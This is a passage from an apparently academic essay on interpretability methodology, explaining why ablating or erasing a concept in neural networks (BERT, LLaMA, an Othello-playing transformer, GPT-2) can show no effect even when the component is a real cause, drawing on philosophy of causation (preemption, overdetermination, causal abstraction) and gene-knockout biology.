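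They also erased part-of-speech information from one earlier layer at a time and trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When BERT could see every word, the information largely came back. The classifiers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after an erasure higher up. When the word itself was hidden, the effect of an erasure at layer 2 lasted, and later classifiers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% that comes from always guessing the most common label.

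A likely reason is that a visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers can work it out again. For a hidden word, later layers depend on what earlier layers have gathered from the rest of the sentence. However, the erasure was only linear, so some of the recovery may have come from information that remained in the layer in a form the classifiers couldn't detect. In either case, an experimenter who erased parts of speech from an early layer and saw little change could not conclude that BERT doesn't use them.

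To prevent this kind of recovery, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input to every layer. The erasures must be fitted in order from the first layer to the last, because each one changes what the following layers compute. Scrubbing parts of speech from Meta's open model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasures left it at 0.69. Erasing a concept from a single layer of BERT had mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't measure how much more effect erasing from every layer has than erasing from one.

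Erasing a concept everywhere can also damage more than that concept. One of the scrubbed models, Pythia 6.9B, ended with an error of 3.57 bits per byte, while predicting each token from its overall frequency alone gives 2.66. Removing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the scrubbing probably broke other things too.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an attempt to stop a language model's responses from derailing by removing one direction at all 80 layers, since later layers could otherwise restore it. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. The direction clearly matters, but some responses still derailed without it. Those may depend on other directions or on a nonlinear form of the same information, or they may have a different cause.

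Wang and Reid found that whether an ablation works can depend on how many directions and how many layers it covers. In one experiment, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. They also studied Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. Each run converts its conclusions into a form close to an output token, and the next run rebuilds the internal representation from that. An ablation in Ouro therefore has to cover every remaining run, or the content returns.

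### Changing the wrong copy

An intervention can also fail because it changes a copy that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer contains two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. The network reads copy 1, while a probe could use either but happens to rely on copy 2. If a researcher uses the probe to decide which numbers to change, only copy 2 will change, and the output will stay the same even though the network depends entirely on copy 1.

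Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, showed that BERT holds some of the same information about grammar in more than one place. They split the 768 numbers that represent each word at layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half carries about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half carried 2.2 units, the second 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had held different information, the whole would have carried at least 4.8.

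To fix this, they applied dropout to the probe's input during training. Because dropout often removes any single copy of the information, the probe learns to use every copy. They then adjusted BERT's activations until the probe decoded a different grammatical structure, and ran the rest of the network.

One test used sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the blank takes "was" if only the dog is tall and "were" if the girl is too. Interventions using standard probes, trained to predict each word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree, had little or no effect on BERT's choice. Interventions using probes trained with 40% dropout moved the choice much further, and in the right direction.

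The more important result concerned a version of BERT trained to answer questions, which earlier work had found no sign of using syntax. Tucker and colleagues gave it ambiguous prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Standard probes produced small or noisy effects, while dropout probes produced larger ones on all three kinds of ambiguity tested. The dropout probes were worse at parsing, so better parsing doesn't explain their larger effects. Tucker and colleagues also improved the model's answers to hard questions by editing in the correct structure. This is good evidence that the model uses syntax, because random damage would seldom improve performance.

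Even with dropout probes, Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, use syntax. They took this as a sign that these models may not use it. That is plausible for the version that always output "it follows" and scored 50%, since supplying the correct structure could have raised its score. The other version already scored 99% on the test in which they supplied the correct structure, so it had almost no room to improve.

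### Editing a board inside a network

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on a 64-square grid and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The network was never shown a board, but its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the squares from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while linear probes never got below 20%.

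Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this board by changing one square, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe decoded the new board, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves legal on that board. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The best edit reduced this to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

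The edit worked best when Li and colleagues started at layer 4 and repeated it at every later layer. They thought editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because attention heads in later layers also take information about the board from earlier moves, which the edit leaves unchanged. In one example, the network reversed the first edit by the next layer, where the probe again read the disc as its original colour. The new colour lasted only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

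The layer where the edits started also mattered. The earliest layers had not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, so edits there did damage. In the last layers, an edit could change the board that the probe read, but the network had too little computation left to work out the new legal moves. An edit can change the right information and still fail because it comes too late, even if the network holds no other copy of it.

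Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to describe the same board. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

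Their result also shows how a careful erasure could have given the wrong answer. A black disc is "mine" on one player's turns and "yours" on the other's. Averaged over all turns, the vectors for black and white discs should be nearly the same, so by the theorem in *LEACE* there would be almost nothing for a linear method to erase. The network would still make legal moves, and a researcher might conclude that it doesn't track the discs.

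The simpler edit changed the predictions only when it covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may keep using information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, which would be redundant encoding, or that it may repair itself, as in the Hydra effect. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

They also found signs of a second way to identify legal moves. Late in the game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal by then, so a simple rule might be enough. Yet editing the board late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board continued to guide the predictions even when the network seemed to have a shortcut.

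### Readable information that the network does not use

Finding the same information in several places does not show that each copy affects the model's output. A probe reading BERT's last layer was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But when Elazar and colleagues erased that information, BERT predicted visible words as well as before (94.0% accuracy before, 94.2% after). For hidden words, erasing it from some of the middle layers did slightly more harm. BERT may use the information in those layers, and it may remain readable afterwards even though nothing later needs it.

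The same caution applies to evidence that many models contain the same information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models' internal representations of the game could be mapped closely onto one another. This strengthens the case that such models learn the layout of the board, but testing whether they use it to choose moves would require edits like those of Li and colleagues.

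What remains after an erasure can be just as ambiguous. For 17 concepts in 29 models, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures how far apart examples with and without the concept lie before and after one direction is removed. Removal reduced this separation by 66.3% on average, but that figure excludes 21 of the 493 combinations, mostly from GPT-2 models, where removal did not reduce the separation at all. The average for the full set would be lower. Even with those cases excluded, about a third of the separation remained on average. This remainder could be a second copy that the model uses, or a trace that has no effect.

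If removing any single unit from a network has little effect, many units may be computing the same thing, or each may contribute a small part of one pattern. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that removing any one unit had almost no effect at any depth, and it separates the two explanations by rank, the number of independent directions that the units span. Duplicates have a low rank because they rise and fall together, while the parts of a distributed pattern vary separately and have a higher one. The rank rose with depth, which suggests duplication in the early layers and distributed patterns in the later ones. The difference matters when many units are removed, because one remaining duplicate can still perform the full computation, whereas a distributed pattern gets worse as more of its parts are lost.

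A probe that finds the marked square in a second channel therefore shows only that this channel could guide the grid agent. Mueller warns that tests that remove one component at a time can miss redundant causes, so the experimenter has to clear both channels together to learn whether the second one does guide the agent.

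## Why can a cause be real when removing it changes nothing?

Suzy throws a large rock at a fragile bottle and the bottle shatters. Nothing else was about to break it. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, treats this as a model case of causation. The but-for test gives the same result, because the bottle would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown the rock. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the modern form of this test from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event C causes an event E if E would not have happened without C.

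An ablation applies the but-for test to part of a network. If a behaviour stops when a head is removed, the head was a cause of it. Concluding that a component was not a cause because removing it changes nothing requires a further assumption, that an effect always depends on its causes in this way. But as Mueller points out, Lewis thought such dependence was sufficient for causation, not necessary.

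### Two rocks and one bottle

Now suppose Billy throws a rock at the same moment, hard enough to break the bottle on its own. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Neither throw therefore passes the but-for test, even though the rocks broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes both act and each is sufficient.

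In preemption, only one of the two potential causes acts. Suppose Billy holds a rock and will throw it only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws, and her rock alone breaks the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have broken it, so her throw fails the test again.

The same two structures can occur in the agent that walks to a marked square. Let A = 1 if one channel marks the target, B = 1 if a second channel does, and Y = 1 if the agent walks there. The agent needs only one of them, so

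Y = max(A, B).

In overdetermination, channels A and B are both 1 from the start. In preemption, A is 1 and B = 1 − A, so B stays at 0 as long as A is 1.

| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| None | B = 1, Y = 1 | B = 0, Y = 1 |
| Remove A | B = 1, Y = 1 | B = 1, Y = 1 |
| Remove B | B = 0, Y = 1 | B = 0, Y = 1 |
| Remove both | B = 0, Y = 0 | B = 0, Y = 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | B = 1, Y = 1 | B = 0, Y = 0 |

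In the first four rows, the agent behaves the same way in both columns. Someone who only watches where it walks can learn that A and B together matter, but not whether B was working all along or took over. To find that out, the experimenter has to read B's activations, which change from 0 to 1 only in preemption, or run the intervention in the last row.

Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup. The table shows that this is true only when the backup is incomplete, and that ablation misses both causes when the backup is complete. With an incomplete backup such as B = 0.9 × (1 − A), removing A would lower Y from 1 to 0.9, and a careful experimenter would notice. GPT-2 small's backup name movers are also incomplete.

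Researchers disagree about which label fits self-repair. Mueller classifies the Hydra effect as preemption, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, classifies it as overdetermination. Preemption is the better label for a backup, and neither label fits a counterweight.

### Holding the other route fixed

The last row of the table contains the main idea of the theory that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to repair the but-for test. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out a later version by Halpern. In this version, a set of variables X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

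1. The outcome actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables which, if we hold them at the values they actually had, lets a change in X prevent the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, B was actually 0. If we hold B at 0 and change A from 1 to 0, Y falls from 1 to max(0, 0) = 0, so A was a cause of Y being 1. B was not a cause, because changing it from 0 to 1 leaves Y at 1. This matches the ordinary judgement that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy, who never threw, did not.

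Overdetermination needs a different test, because holding B at its actual value of 1 keeps Y at 1 whatever happens to A. Setting both A and B to 0 prevents the outcome, but setting only one of them to 0 does not. The cause is therefore the pair, and each channel is part of it.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the method to a loan. A bank refuses all women, and it refuses men who fail a credit check. Alice has bad credit, but the bank refuses her without checking it. If she had been a man, she would have failed the check and been refused anyway. The method still identifies her sex as the cause because it holds fixed the fact that no check took place. If only her sex changes and there is still no check, she gets the loan. Her credit played no part in the refusal because the bank never checked it.

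A component's direct effect is a similar measure, because it leaves out how later components respond. It describes what the component was doing before anyone intervened, rather than what would happen if it were actually removed, just as a male applicant with bad credit would not in practice have escaped the check.

Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, reaches a similar result from a definition that scientists may find more familiar. On his interventionist account, X causes Y in a given background if and only if some possible intervention on X in that background would change Y or its probability. In the two-channel example, A causes Y when B = 0 but not when B = 1. If ablating A changes nothing while B = 1, the experimenter can correctly conclude that A doesn't cause Y in that background, but shouldn't extend the conclusion to other backgrounds. Unlike Halpern's definition, Woodward's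 doesn't require the background to be the actual one, so an experimenter may set B to 0 first and then test A.

### Removed and replaced with what?

Halpern's definition gives odd results when the causes are unequal. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, doing so would have saved him, so she is a cause on her own and the third condition excludes Jane. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would still have received a full dose had either woman alone acted differently. He would have lived only if Jane had given nothing and Julie half, so both women are part of the cause. Jane did the same thing in both cases, and Dyrkolbotn objects that her role shouldn't depend on options Julie never took.

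Every ablation requires a choice of replacement value, and the result can depend on that choice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small language model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their values hardly varied from one question to another, typically by 0.12 on activations of about 2.5. These neurons are therefore a cause of the answer when the comparison is with zero, but not when it is with any value they normally take on such questions, and there is no sign that they hold information specific to Paris.

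A failed ablation is ambiguous in the same way. If the replacement value is close to the original, or serves the network equally well, the experiment has tested a difference too small to matter.

### What faithfulness assumes

Statisticians who infer causes from data often assume faithfulness. Roughly, this means that if two variables show no dependence, even after accounting for the variables that directly affect them, neither causes the other. Anyone who concludes that a component had no causal role because ablating it changed nothing is making a similar assumption about interventions.

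Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* explains how removing a real cause can change nothing. Eating fish raises the body's levels of both omega-3 fatty acids and mercury. Suppose that each weekly portion lowers the risk of dementia by 0.4 points through the omega-3s and raises it by 0.4 points through the mercury. The risk would then be the same however much fish people ate, even though fish affects it in two ways. In a neural network, a component that cancels everything another component adds would hide the other's effect in the same way.

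The usual defence of faithfulness is that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If the strengths of the two routes could have taken any value, the chance of their cancelling exactly is zero. Boone replies that this defence does not suit systems that maintain a function despite disturbance. A thermostat, for example, is built to keep a room's temperature almost independent of the weather outside. Boone suggests that hidden causes may be overwhelmingly likely in such systems. The same doubt applies to trained networks, because training adjusts the weights to improve the output rather than drawing them at random. Even an inexact balance can mislead an experimenter if the remaining effect is too small for the experiment to detect.

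Preemption also violates faithfulness, because when B = 1 − A, the output max(A, 1 − A) is 1 whether A is 0 or 1. In overdetermination, the violation may come from the choice of test cases. If some mazes leave the second channel blank, Y depends on A in those mazes, and a broad enough sample reveals this. Boone notes that most robust functions are robust only within a range, so a larger disturbance or a wider set of conditions can expose a previously undetected cause.

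### Mueller's argument about interpretability

Mueller argues that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes because nearly all its causal methods are versions of the but-for test. Two people seldom throw rocks at one bottle at the same instant, but all the neurons in a layer act at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Mueller also takes it as a sign of redundancy that researchers can delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance.

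Even when removing a redundant component has a measurable effect, that effect can be misleadingly small. Suppose two neurons each send 0.9 to a third, whose output cannot exceed 1. The third neuron outputs 1 when both are active, 0.9 when one is removed, and 0 when both are removed. Either neuron alone can produce 90% of the full output, but removing just one lowers the output by only 10%. Researchers who map circuits usually keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold. A threshold of 20% would exclude both neurons, and the resulting map would show no cause for the third neuron's output.

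Mueller argues that missing a few components could matter even when there are thousands, because a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the method would then keep missing the same kinds. This is the most important part of the argument for anyone looking for goals. An agent needs its target at every step, so the target is a plausible candidate for redundant storage, though that is a guess.

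Mueller also describes causal chains in which the first event has no effect on the last. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one component of a network may strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, even though the first has no effect on the output.

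An experimenter who measures only a model's output can miss causes inside it. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, had found an internal feature that helps it continue numbered lists, but nothing that led to the feature, because the search kept only what changed the model's output. Mueller repeated the search, measuring the feature's own activity instead, and found a chain in which the first layer detects individual numbers, the next detects runs of numbers, and the third detects runs that increase. A researcher who edits an agent's supposed target and sees no change in its route could likewise check whether the edit changed any later step inside the agent.

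Mueller's main practical proposal is to add signals as well as remove them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with a small example why this helps. An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The behaviour is explained perfectly well by saying that the output comes from A, from B, or from both. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help choose between the first two, because they are equally simple. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which refutes the explanation that mentions only B. Doing the same with B refutes the explanation that mentions only A.

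The example is easy because we know where the two routes are. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem, according to the paper. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes one practical result. When a network can do without any one of several connections, a search that prunes them one by one has to keep some and drop others, and a slight change in the input data can change which ones it keeps. The search then returns circuits that look different but perform the same computation.

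### Has anyone found overdetermination in a language model?

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found backups and had found the same information in several places, but they had not found a group of components that were all active and each enough to produce the output alone. Mueller added that when several components push an output the same way, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference. *Representation in large language models* (2025) nonetheless calls overdetermination ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks. That paper uses the word interchangeably with redundancy, and the claim that redundancy is ubiquitous is looser and much better supported.

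*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a positive finding. It studies GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and sorts the model's connections into three types. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, which is the max function again, any one input is enough. In an ADDER, the inputs add up.

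Patching in both directions distinguishes OR, AND and additive connections. Spoiling one connection at a time in a working run often misses OR gates, because the remaining input keeps the gate working, while restoring one at a time in a spoiled run often misses AND gates. Chen and colleagues classed connections that only the restoring search found as OR, those that only the spoiling search found as AND, and those that both found as additive. They then checked these classes by removing one or two connections into the same component, and found that removing one connection to an OR gate had little effect. The inputs to an OR gate also almost always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect if they were interchangeable.

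This is decent evidence that something close to overdetermination occurs in a real language model, though an old and small one. It does not show that such cases are common. Additive connections contributed far more to the output than the other two types. The proportions also depended on the search method: one method returned nearly equal numbers of the three types, while another returned mostly additive connections. Additive connections are also misclassified if one search returns more connections than the other, so Chen and colleagues had to match the number returned by each.

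Other results look like redundancy but probably arise because the neurons' effects add up. Yavuz asked three small models questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question, whose answer is Simba, made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This kind of copying had the same kind of effect in 28 of the 32 cases tested. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

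That shows several sufficient ways to change an answer, not several sufficient causes of the original one. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and each of four neurons can shift the balance by 2. Any two of them will reverse the answer, so separate pairs both work, even though each neuron has a clear effect of its own. Yavuz's measurements are consistent with this. Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of groups well, accounting for 84% to 90% of the variation, and groups tended to do slightly less than the sum of their members. Under overdetermination, groups would do much more than that sum, since each member alone does nothing. Separate groups were also more common where the model's original lead was small, as expected if a modest shift is enough to reverse the answer. This evidence is limited, however, by how the 12 neurons were selected. Yavuz ranked neurons by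 their measured or estimated effects when changed alone, and Mueller argues that such a ranking leaves out redundant ones.

When many components each add a little to a result, a yes-or-no measure can make them look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take images as input, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads push the output toward the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 heads changed the answer, removing any single one did not. But removing a single head still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so each contributed. Qwen-VL mostly has many heads with small effects, which an experimenter who recorded only the answers would mistake for spares. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Much of an agent's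 behaviour is also all-or-nothing, such as whether it turns left.

Some cases are hard to classify. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence that it has seen before. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 large) and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. Removing 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1% of it, while removing a control set drawn from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%. The five heads in GPT-2 large may have had full substitutes or backups that responded to their loss, or they may have done only a small share of a job that many heads do together.

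Strict overdetermination seems to be the rarer problem on this evidence. Small additive contributions and partial backups are better documented, and either can make a single ablation appear to fail.

### Knocking out genes

Biologists have had this problem for longer. To knock out a gene, they replace it with nonfunctional DNA in embryonic stem cells, usually from mice, and breed animals in which both copies are broken. They then infer what the gene does from any abnormalities in the animal. The method works. Boone cites a 2012 review by Schofield and colleagues in which about 8,200 of some 25,000 mouse genes had a known effect on the animal. About 15% of knockouts kill the animal during development. But many knockouts seem to have no effect, up to 30% according to the philosopher Sandra Mitchell and 10% to 15% according to a 2007 review by Barbaric and colleagues.

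Some of these genes have duplicates. In 2003 Zhenglong Gu and colleagues examined yeast strains that each lacked a different gene, covering nearly every gene in the organism. *Generating robustness*, in The Scientist, reports that deleting a gene was less often fatal if it had a duplicate, and that the more alike the two copies were, the more often one made up for the loss of the other. Deleting the more active copy did more harm. The remaining copy therefore often compensated only in part.

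In other cases the gene does have an effect, but nobody has looked in the right place. Mice without the melanocortin 5 receptor seemed normal in appearance, growth, behaviour and many blood tests. Then Chen and colleagues, in a 1997 study that Boone describes, made the mice swim for three minutes as part of an unrelated stress test and noticed that they stayed wet. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as those of other mice, because certain glands did not work, and they had trouble keeping warm. The German Mouse Clinic, which runs standard tests on mice, examined more than 80 knockout lines in its first few years and found previously unknown effects in 95% of them. Mario Capecchi, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing the knockout technique, did not believe in complete redundancy and thought that if a knockout seems to do nothing, the researchers are not looking correctly.

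Biologists also suspect that apparently redundant parts matter when conditions are bad. The gene *shavenbaby* has several stretches of DNA that switch it on, including remote "shadow" ones that seem to duplicate the work of the nearer ones. Deleting the shadow region had a very mild effect, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Developmental buffering, or how to live with your bad genes* (2010), and the researchers who deleted it wanted to know whether such regions protect development against changes in the environment. Similarly, if removing part of an agent changes little in easy mazes, that part might still matter in harder ones.

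How a system compensates can also depend on how long the part has been missing. Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, fire in bursts that depend on sodium flowing into the cell. In 2005 Swensen and Bean reduced this flow with a fast-acting drug, and the bursts continued until the sodium current was down by roughly half. The drug had changed the shape of the cell's electrical spikes, which halved the outward flow of potassium and so offset the lost sodium current. They also studied mice born without the gene for one type of sodium channel. These mice's Purkinje cells still fired in bursts, but they had gained calcium current, and their potassium channels had become less responsive to calcium.

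Ablating a component during a run resembles the drug, because the weights stay the same and the network can respond only through connections it already has. Removing a component and then training the network further resembles the knockout, since training can change the remaining weights to make up for the loss. A finding about compensation in one kind of experiment may therefore not apply to the other.

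### Can parts be changed one at a time?

Mitchell draws a more radical conclusion from the knockouts. Knockout experiments assume what philosophers call modularity. On Woodward's definition, which Boone quotes, a set of equations describes a system's causes only if we can intervene on any one variable and disrupt only the equation for that variable. If you pull back the hammer of a mousetrap by hand, you override whatever normally sets its position, but the spring still drives it with the same force as before. Nancy Cartwright calls modular systems "epistemically convenient" because an experimenter can vary one factor, hold the rest fixed and observe the effect.

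Mitchell accepts that a spare copy of a gene is a modest problem, because researchers can find the copy and remove it too. Her argument concerns animals that look normal even after every copy is gone. She thinks that in some of them the network of genes has reorganised itself, so that some genes now do different jobs. Boone compares this to a petrol engine that turns itself into a diesel engine when its spark plugs fail. If removing one part changes what the other parts do, researchers cannot alter that part alone, and the experiment does not show how the intact system works. Mitchell concludes that such systems need new concepts of causation and new methods.

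Boone thinks this conclusion is premature. Many of the silent knockouts may have effects that no one has found, and a researcher who assumes modularity has a reason to keep looking. Where real compensation occurs, it usually works through feedback. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first and then adjusts, so for a while we can see what the leg was contributing. In the Purkinje cells, the drug changed the spikes, and the spikes changed the potassium current. The result followed from the same rules as before, including the one that relates potassium to the cell's firing. The compensation was a further effect of the intervention, which modularity allows.

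Woodward's position is less strict than the one Mitchell attacks. He discusses how biologists map the genes that control a sea urchin's development by disrupting each gene and noting what changes downstream. He remarks that a case where the disruption switches on a third gene needs a more complex treatment. He also agrees that many biological systems don't behave much like machines, and he regards this as a matter of degree. In some of them, a broad pattern of connections may make the difference, whatever the details of the parts.

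Boone's answer is clearly right for a neural network during a single run, because each remaining component computes the same function as before and only its inputs have changed. Mitchell's worry is stronger when a network keeps learning after the removal, since its weights can then change too.

Yet a modular system can still seem to reorganise itself if the researcher's description leaves something out. In the preempted channel, Y = max(A, B) and B = 1 − A. Setting A to 0 changes neither equation, and together they predict Y = 1. A researcher who doesn't know about B will have written Y = A, which fits everything the intact agent does. That equation predicts that the agent will stop, so when it keeps walking, the rule connecting A to its behaviour seems to have changed, when in fact the rule was incomplete from the start. The failed ablation refutes the diagram in which the only arrow to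 the agent's behaviour comes from A, but the researcher still has to find out whether to add an arrow from somewhere else or erase the one from A.

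## When does an intervention change the goal and not just one part that carries it?

The coarse description of the grid agent treats the target as a single variable, but several parts of the network may carry it. If so, an experimenter can change exactly what one part carries without changing the target. To tell when the target itself has changed, we need a rule that maps changes in activations to changes in the coarse description.

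### Translating between levels

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) supplies such a rule. It represents both the network and the coarse description as causal models, which are lists of variables with a function for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations. The coarse model of the grid agent has variables for the agent's position, the walls, the target and the next step. An alignment gives each coarse variable its own set of activations, with no overlap between sets, and a map from the states of that set to the variable's values. It may leave some activations out.

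The coarse model is an abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether we intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene:

τ(network after *i*) = coarse model after ω(*i*).

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the coarse variables, and ω translates an intervention *i* on the activations into an intervention on those variables. For the grid agent, putting the relevant activations into their "bottom right corner" state should produce the same next step as writing "bottom right corner" into the coarse model.

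Under this definition, many edits don't correspond to any intervention on the coarse model. To count as setting the target, an intervention has to put the whole matched set into a state that the map assigns to the new value. Fixing one member of the set leaves the others free, so it doesn't determine the target, and ω is undefined for it. The map is also incomplete. Geiger and colleagues build it by running both models on the same inputs and recording which activation state goes with which coarse value, so a state that no input produces gets no value.

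*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that shows what can go wrong with a partial edit. Part of the network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. One neuron outputs the first input minus the second, or 0 if the result is negative, and another does the same with the inputs swapped. Both neurons output 0 when the inputs are the same, and exactly one outputs 1 when they differ. The coarse variable "same or different" therefore matches the pair of neurons, and neither neuron has the information alone.

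On the inputs 1 and 0, the network's two neurons are at 1 and 0. If we copy in only the first neuron's value from a run on 0 and 1, both neurons are at 0. This sets the variable to "same", although the inputs differed in both runs. If we copy in only the second neuron's value instead, both are at 1, a state that no input produces. Later neurons receive only the sum of the two, which is normally 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". It is now 2, so the variable has no value.

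The matched set can also consist of directions that run across many neurons, rather than whole neurons or heads. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on a larger version of this task, judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers could not match its neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the coordinates of a layer so that each new coordinate combined many neurons. An experimenter who edits only whole components could miss such a variable, however many components the search covers.

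Interventions often put a network into states that no input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying single coordinates between enough runs will always produce such states, unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three widely used intervention methods shift activations away from their natural range in real language models.

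An intervention can put a network into a state that it wouldn't reach naturally. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but Grant and colleagues show with constructed examples that such a state can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, or change behaviour only in situations that the experimenter didn't test. They worry mainly about interventions that seem to succeed for the wrong reason. The same possibilities make a failed intervention weaker evidence, since an agent that behaves as before might be using a pathway that it normally wouldn't, or might have changed in a way that the experimenter didn't measure.

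### Five copies of one target

Suppose an agent at a junction turns left or right depending on where its target is. Five layers each carry a copy of the target's location, 1 for "right" and 0 for "left", and in the intact agent the copies always agree. The agent's score for "right" exceeds its score for "left" by 10 × (average of the copies − 0.5). If we call this difference the lead, the agent turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^−lead).

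| Copies changed to "left" | Average | Lead of "right" | Probability of "right" | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 99.3% | right |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 95.3% | right |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 73.1% | right |
| 3 | 0.4 | −1 | 26.9% | left |
| 5 | 0.0 | −5 | 0.7% | left |

Editing one copy moves the average a fifth of the way from "right" to "left", and the agent still turns right. Whether the target has changed depends on how we map the copies' states to the target. If we build the map as Geiger and colleagues do, the target has a value only when all five copies agree. After the edit, one copy is at 0 and four are at 1, so the target has no value and the coarse model makes no prediction about what the agent will do. We could instead extend the map so that the target is "right" whenever the average is above 0.5. The target is then still "right" after the edit, and the coarse model correctly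 predicts that the agent will turn right. With either map, the unchanged turn doesn't count against the claim that the agent has a target, but it does refute the narrower claim that only the edited layer carries the target.

An experimenter who records only the chosen action would see no difference between the first three rows of the table, although the lead falls from 5 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy, the standard score for an alignment, has the same limitation because it measures only how often the network and the coarse model give the same output after an intervention.

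Recording probabilities helps only if the agent is somewhat unsure. If the multiplier were 30 instead of 10, the intact lead would be 15, and editing one copy would lower the probability of "right" only from 99.99997% to 99.99%. The lead would drop by 6, which an experimenter who measured scores would almost certainly notice. If any one copy were enough, as in overdetermination, editing one would not change even the lead.

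### Patching GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

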